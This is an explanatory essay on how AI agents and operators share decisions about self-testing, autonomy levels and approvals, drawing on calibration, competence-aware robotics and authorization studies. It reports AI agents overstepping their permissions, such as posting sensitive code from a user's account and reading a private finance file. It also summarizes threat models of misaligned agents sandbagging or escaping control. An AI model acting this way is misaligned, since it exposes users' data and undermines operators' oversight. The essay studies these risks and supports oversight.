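The best reason to leave the decision to the agent is that it can look at the particular task. Suppose one in ten migrations includes names in several alphabets, and the agent completes only half of those but 99% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 94%. Operators who know only that figure, and require a 90% chance of success, would let it attempt every migration. If each success gains 1 and each failure loses 9, they would average 0.41 per migration. An agent that recognized the difficult migrations and declined them would average 0.81.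 Operators could write a rule about alphabets if they knew about the problem, but an agent reading the tables may notice obstacles nobody anticipated.

The agent is also present when it is time to commit. Operators may have approved the migration on Monday after a successful rehearsal, but by Thursday another team may have added a column, or the disk may be nearly full. A check just before the switch would reveal either problem.

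One argument for leaving the judgment to operators is that they have records of how thousands of runs turned out, whereas an agent often starts a task with no memory of earlier ones. For the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested, the average success rate was a better forecast than any of the agents' self-assessments.

Operators can also enforce a decision by restricting the agent's access. An agent may dismiss a failed pilot as a fluke, but it can't delete a database table if its credentials only let it read. This protection works even when the agent is overconfident and sees little reason to test itself.

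Operators can be overconfident too. After her agent had worked well for weeks on a small practice inbox, Summer Yue was convinced it was safe to use on the real one.

### Dividing the decision

The agent knows more than its operators about the task, but they know more about the agent. In *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) measured how much the operators' knowledge can add. In a study that preceded their experiment with nine contracts, they asked models to forecast their success on short programming exercises. They then calculated what each model would earn by accepting every exercise with a forecast above some threshold, gaining 1 for each success and losing 1 for each failure. They weighted the exercises so that each model could solve half.

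With these stakes, an agent with accurate forecasts should accept an exercise when it forecasts at least a 50% chance of success. GPT-4.1 was so overconfident that it would have accepted every exercise at that threshold and earned nothing. Barkan and colleagues then used its actual results to choose a threshold of 97%, which raised its earnings to about 0.1 per exercise. A model with perfect self-knowledge would have earned 0.5 per exercise.

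The forecasts were the same in both cases. The profit came from combining the model's ranking of the exercises with a record of how often such forecasts came true. The figure slightly overstates the profit, because the same results were used to set the threshold and to measure the profit. The advantage disappeared when a model could solve nearly all of the exercises or hardly any. Operators can use such a record to correct an agent's confidence, but they can't add information that its forecasts lack.

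This suggests a division of responsibility along the following lines.

| Decision | Who should make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How bad a failure would be, and so the threshold | Operators | They know what the data is worth and bear the loss |
| Which tests the agent may run | Operators | A test can do damage or expose data |
| What to test in this task | Agent, with a required minimum from the operators | The agent can see unusual features of the task |
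| Whether a test passed | A separate program or a person | The agent may misread its own results |
| Whether to stop | Either | Stopping early usually loses less than a failed migration |
| Whether to commit | Both must agree | Each can catch mistakes that the other misses |

Requiring both the agent and the operators' checks to approve a migration prevents more failures, but it also blocks more migrations that would succeed. If each misses half of the migrations that would fail, and their mistakes are independent, only a quarter of those migrations go ahead. But if each also blocks 5% of the migrations that would succeed, together they block almost 10%. Requiring both approvals is worthwhile when a failure loses nine times what a success gains, but not when the agent can easily undo its work.

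### Autonomy that a robot has to earn

Operators can let an agent's permissions change over time. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot with four levels of autonomy. The robot starts with little autonomy in difficult situations and gains more as it learns how people respond to its actions.

| Level | What happens | What the robot can learn from |
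|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | A person performs the action | No approval or override signal |
| 1: verified | The robot asks before acting | Approval or disapproval |
| 2: supervised | The robot acts while a person watches | An override, or its absence |
| 3: unsupervised | The robot acts alone | No approval or override signal |

The robot plans with three models. One describes its surroundings and what its actions do. Another, the autonomy profile, lists the levels that people currently allow for each action in each situation. The last predicts how a person will respond. Together they give the probability that an action taken in situation $s$ at level $l$ leads to situation $s'$:

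$$P(s')=\begin{cases}H(s') & l=0\\ \lambda_{\text{yes}}\,T(s')+\lambda_{\text{no}}\,[s'=s] & l=1\\ (1-\lambda_{\text{over}})\,T(s')+\lambda_{\text{over}}\,H(s') & l=2\\ T(s') & l=3\end{cases}$$

Here $T$ describes the results of the robot's own action and $H$ the results when a person takes control. The $\lambda$ terms are the predicted chances of approval, disapproval and an override, and $[s'=s]$ equals 1 if the robot stays where it is and 0 otherwise. Among the plans that the autonomy profile allows, the robot then picks the one with the lowest expected cost, which includes people's time.

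For example, suppose that asking for approval costs 1, watching the robot costs 0.5 and an override costs another 5. If people override the robot 30% of the time, supervision costs 0.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 2, so it is cheaper to ask first. Supervision becomes cheaper once overrides fall below 10%. (This ignores the delay when a person says no.)

The robot needs a person's approval before it uses a level of autonomy that its profile forbids. It sometimes proposes trying a neighbouring level, and does so more often when that level looks more efficient. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration. They recommend starting with tight limits where failure would have serious consequences and looser ones elsewhere.

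Basich and colleagues define a robot's competence as the most efficient level of autonomy it could use if it knew exactly how people would respond. Competence therefore depends on the supervisor as well as the robot. If the supervisor underrates the robot and keeps overriding it, its competence by this definition stays low, however well it can do the job. They prove that the robot will eventually settle on the best level if situations recur often enough, people respond consistently, and people will allow each step towards that level.

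In one test, a simulated robot delivered packages across a campus. At doors and crosswalks, it could at first only hand over control or ask for approval. The table shows how it divided its actions between the levels when it repeated the same delivery.

| Level | Start | Delivery 25 | Delivery 100 | Delivery 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person acts | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Robot asks first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
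| Person watches | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Robot acts alone | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By the 150th delivery, after about 275 responses from the supervisor, the robot was using the best level in almost every situation it could meet on its route. It had also learned where it still needed help, and a person still performed one action in eight. When the start and destination changed every time, the robot needed about 450 deliveries and 375 responses to learn the whole campus. In another simulation, a self-driving car learned to pass an obstacle by entering the oncoming lane. It found the best level for almost 90% of situations with fewer than 60 responses.

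These results measure how well the machines learned what people would allow, not how safely they behaved. By the calculation for pilot tests with no failures, the failure rate could still be almost 5% even after 60 successes in a row, which is far too high for driving into oncoming traffic. The method therefore relies on the supervisor to judge ability correctly. For an irreversible action, operators should also require a track record long enough to match the stakes before they grant more autonomy.

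### When the supervisor knows something the robot doesn't

A robot may also misunderstand why people approve some actions and refuse others. Suppose a supervisor lets it open light doors but not heavy ones, and the robot's model doesn't include weight. The supervisor approves half of its requests, which seems random to the robot, so it keeps asking at every door.

*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) uses this inconsistency to find features missing from the robot's model. The robot looks for a situation where it can't predict the supervisor's response, then searches its sensor data for a feature that would explain the inconsistency. It tests the best candidate on responses it set aside earlier, and adds the feature to its model if predictions improve enough.

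In a simulated campus with varied deliveries, the improved robot learned the best level for nearly every situation, while the standard robot barely improved. When both repeated a single delivery, the standard robot chose the best level in fewer than 40% of the situations it had met, more than 40 percentage points below the improved robot, even though it had received over 100 more responses. But the improved robot never learned what mattered at crosswalks on that route, because it used only one.

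An agent migrating data could use the same idea. If an engineer approves some batches and rejects others that look identical to the agent, the agent should find out why before it proposes another. Operators could also set the levels separately for each kind of action. The agent might read tables on its own, copy records under supervision and ask before deleting anything.

Supervision is little use for a deletion that finishes in a second, because nobody can intervene in time. Basich and colleagues' car, by contrast, needed a person watching and ready to take over, because stopping in the oncoming lane to wait for approval would have been dangerous. The safest level therefore depends on whether there is more time to intervene before the action or during it.

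The method's guarantee also assumes that the machine's abilities stay the same, so a replacement model should start with less autonomy than the old one had earned.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers can also try to improve the agent's own judgement. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that sets out the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) criticizes the constitution's treatment of AI consciousness, but quotes Anthropic's statement that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes how Claude behaves. Such a document influences an agent's choices but, unlike a permission, doesn't limit what it can do.

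OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025, version of 27 October), distinguishes two ways a model can cause harm by accident. The model may misunderstand what the user wants, in which case it should work out which actions depend on its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. It may also understand the task but carry it out badly. To reduce that harm, OpenAI wants models to control side effects, try to avoid errors, express uncertainty and stay within bounds.

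Asking questions helps with misunderstandings but not with poor execution. A pilot or a rehearsal would be a sensible way to follow OpenAI's advice about avoiding errors. But none of these measures is strictly a self-test, and an agent could express uncertainty without having tested anything.

Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for public consultation in September 2026. The draft focuses on human control, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, and Microsoft intends it to guide model development from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task if they can complete it only by working around the rules. These requirements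 cover what an agent is allowed to do. An agent could meet all of them and still botch a migration that its operators had approved, so operators who want self-tests should ask for them explicitly.

### Too many tests and too many approvals

One objection to constant testing is that it would waste time and wear out the people who review the results. If an agent makes 1,000 changes a day and an engineer spends a minute reviewing each, the reviews take nearly 17 hours. The engineer would soon start approving changes without reading them.

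The agent doesn't need to test every change, though, since a test is useful only if it could alter a decision that matters. If 30 of the 1,000 changes are irreversible, reviewing those takes half an hour. A program can grade many of the tests, so people see only failures and unclear cases.

The delivery robot's results are somewhat encouraging. Most of its requests for help came early, and it learned only from help it needed anyway, so the supervisor did no extra work just to train it. But these were simulations, and the theory assumes that people respond consistently. A tired engineer who approves everything would meet that assumption, yet the robot would learn that it could do anything, and the same engineer would probably approve its requests for more autonomy. Operators can check for this by occasionally including a request that a careful reviewer should refuse, set up so that approving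 it does no harm.

### When a test exceeds the agent's permission

An agent's self-test can itself be unauthorized. Permission to migrate a customer database doesn't automatically include permission to copy it to another server for a rehearsal. A pilot migration changes real customers' records, and even when an agent only searches for possible obstacles, it can end up reading files it shouldn't.

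Agents often overstep in this way on ordinary tasks. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions into 286 simulated tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing it, and which actions the user has not authorized. One agent, for instance, had permission to read a programming forum for help with an error, but used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

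In the simulation, agents could take the unauthorized actions but could also finish the task without them. Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three kinds of agent software, totaling 6,864 runs. The agents took unauthorized actions in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and software to 26.6% for the worst.

| Runs compared | Overstepped |
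|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Overstepping would do direct harm | 17.9% |
| Overstepping would do no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions planted in the task | 17.6% |
| Ordinary pressures, such as a vague request | 23.5% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing | 14.0% |
| Agent didn't ask | 21.6% |

The agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, so competence did not keep them from overstepping. It is also unclear whether they were more careful when overstepping would do harm, because the difference could be due to chance.

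The 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday work, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations that had already led agents astray. They counted only the unauthorized actions they had listed in advance, so the agents may have overstepped in other ways too. They didn't study self-tests separately, but one run shows how gathering information can go wrong. A user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the computer's running programs and settings, searched the user's home directory, read a private finance file, and then ran out of steps. An agent checking a server before a migration could easily do the same.

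In all four models, agents overstepped less often when they asked the user first. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the software, the effort and the type of task, the odds of overstepping were 40% lower when the agent asked. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may ask more readily when a boundary is easy to see. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every unauthorized proposal, which a busy person might not do.

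Operators can avoid much of the problem by authorizing tests in advance. For a migration, they could provide a copy of the database with invented customer details, a read-only login, and a list of ten real customers who have agreed to go first. The agent could run any test within those limits without asking, and would need approval for anything else. This takes some preparation, but it removes a reason for the agent to skip the tests. Operators should enforce the limits technically where possible, because in more than two thirds of the runs in the study, the agent asked the user nothing before finishing the work.

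### Who benefits from accurate self-knowledge?

Better self-knowledge would also help an agent that was being misused, or a misaligned one, which pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Barkan and colleagues argue that such an agent could choose the harmful attempts most likely to succeed and avoid failures that would expose it. They modelled scenarios in which an agent acquires resources, deliberately underperforms in tests or escapes human control. The models they tested in 2025 predicted their own success poorly, but well enough to affect the risk. More capable models predicted no better in eight of the nine comparisons across model families and scenarios.

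That is only mildly reassuring, since developers can train models to forecast better. Overconfidence is also a poor safeguard to keep, because it makes ordinary agents destroy things by accident, and a failed malicious act can still do harm.

However, operators can get much of the benefit without making the agent better at judging itself. GPT-4.1 went from earning nothing to making a profit because someone with its results moved the threshold, while the model's beliefs stayed the same. Operators can keep such corrections in separate software and apply them only to the tasks they assign. They can't rely on this indefinitely, because a model might learn to correct its own overconfidence from its training data or from information it sees while working, as Barkan and colleagues point out.

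Operators can supervise pilot runs and rehearsals more easily than a model's improved sense of its own ability. These tests use tools, so operators can log them and investigate any that aren't part of an assigned task. When a logged pilot run and better training in forecasting would protect a database equally well, the pilot run is safer, because operators learn at least as much from it as the agent does.
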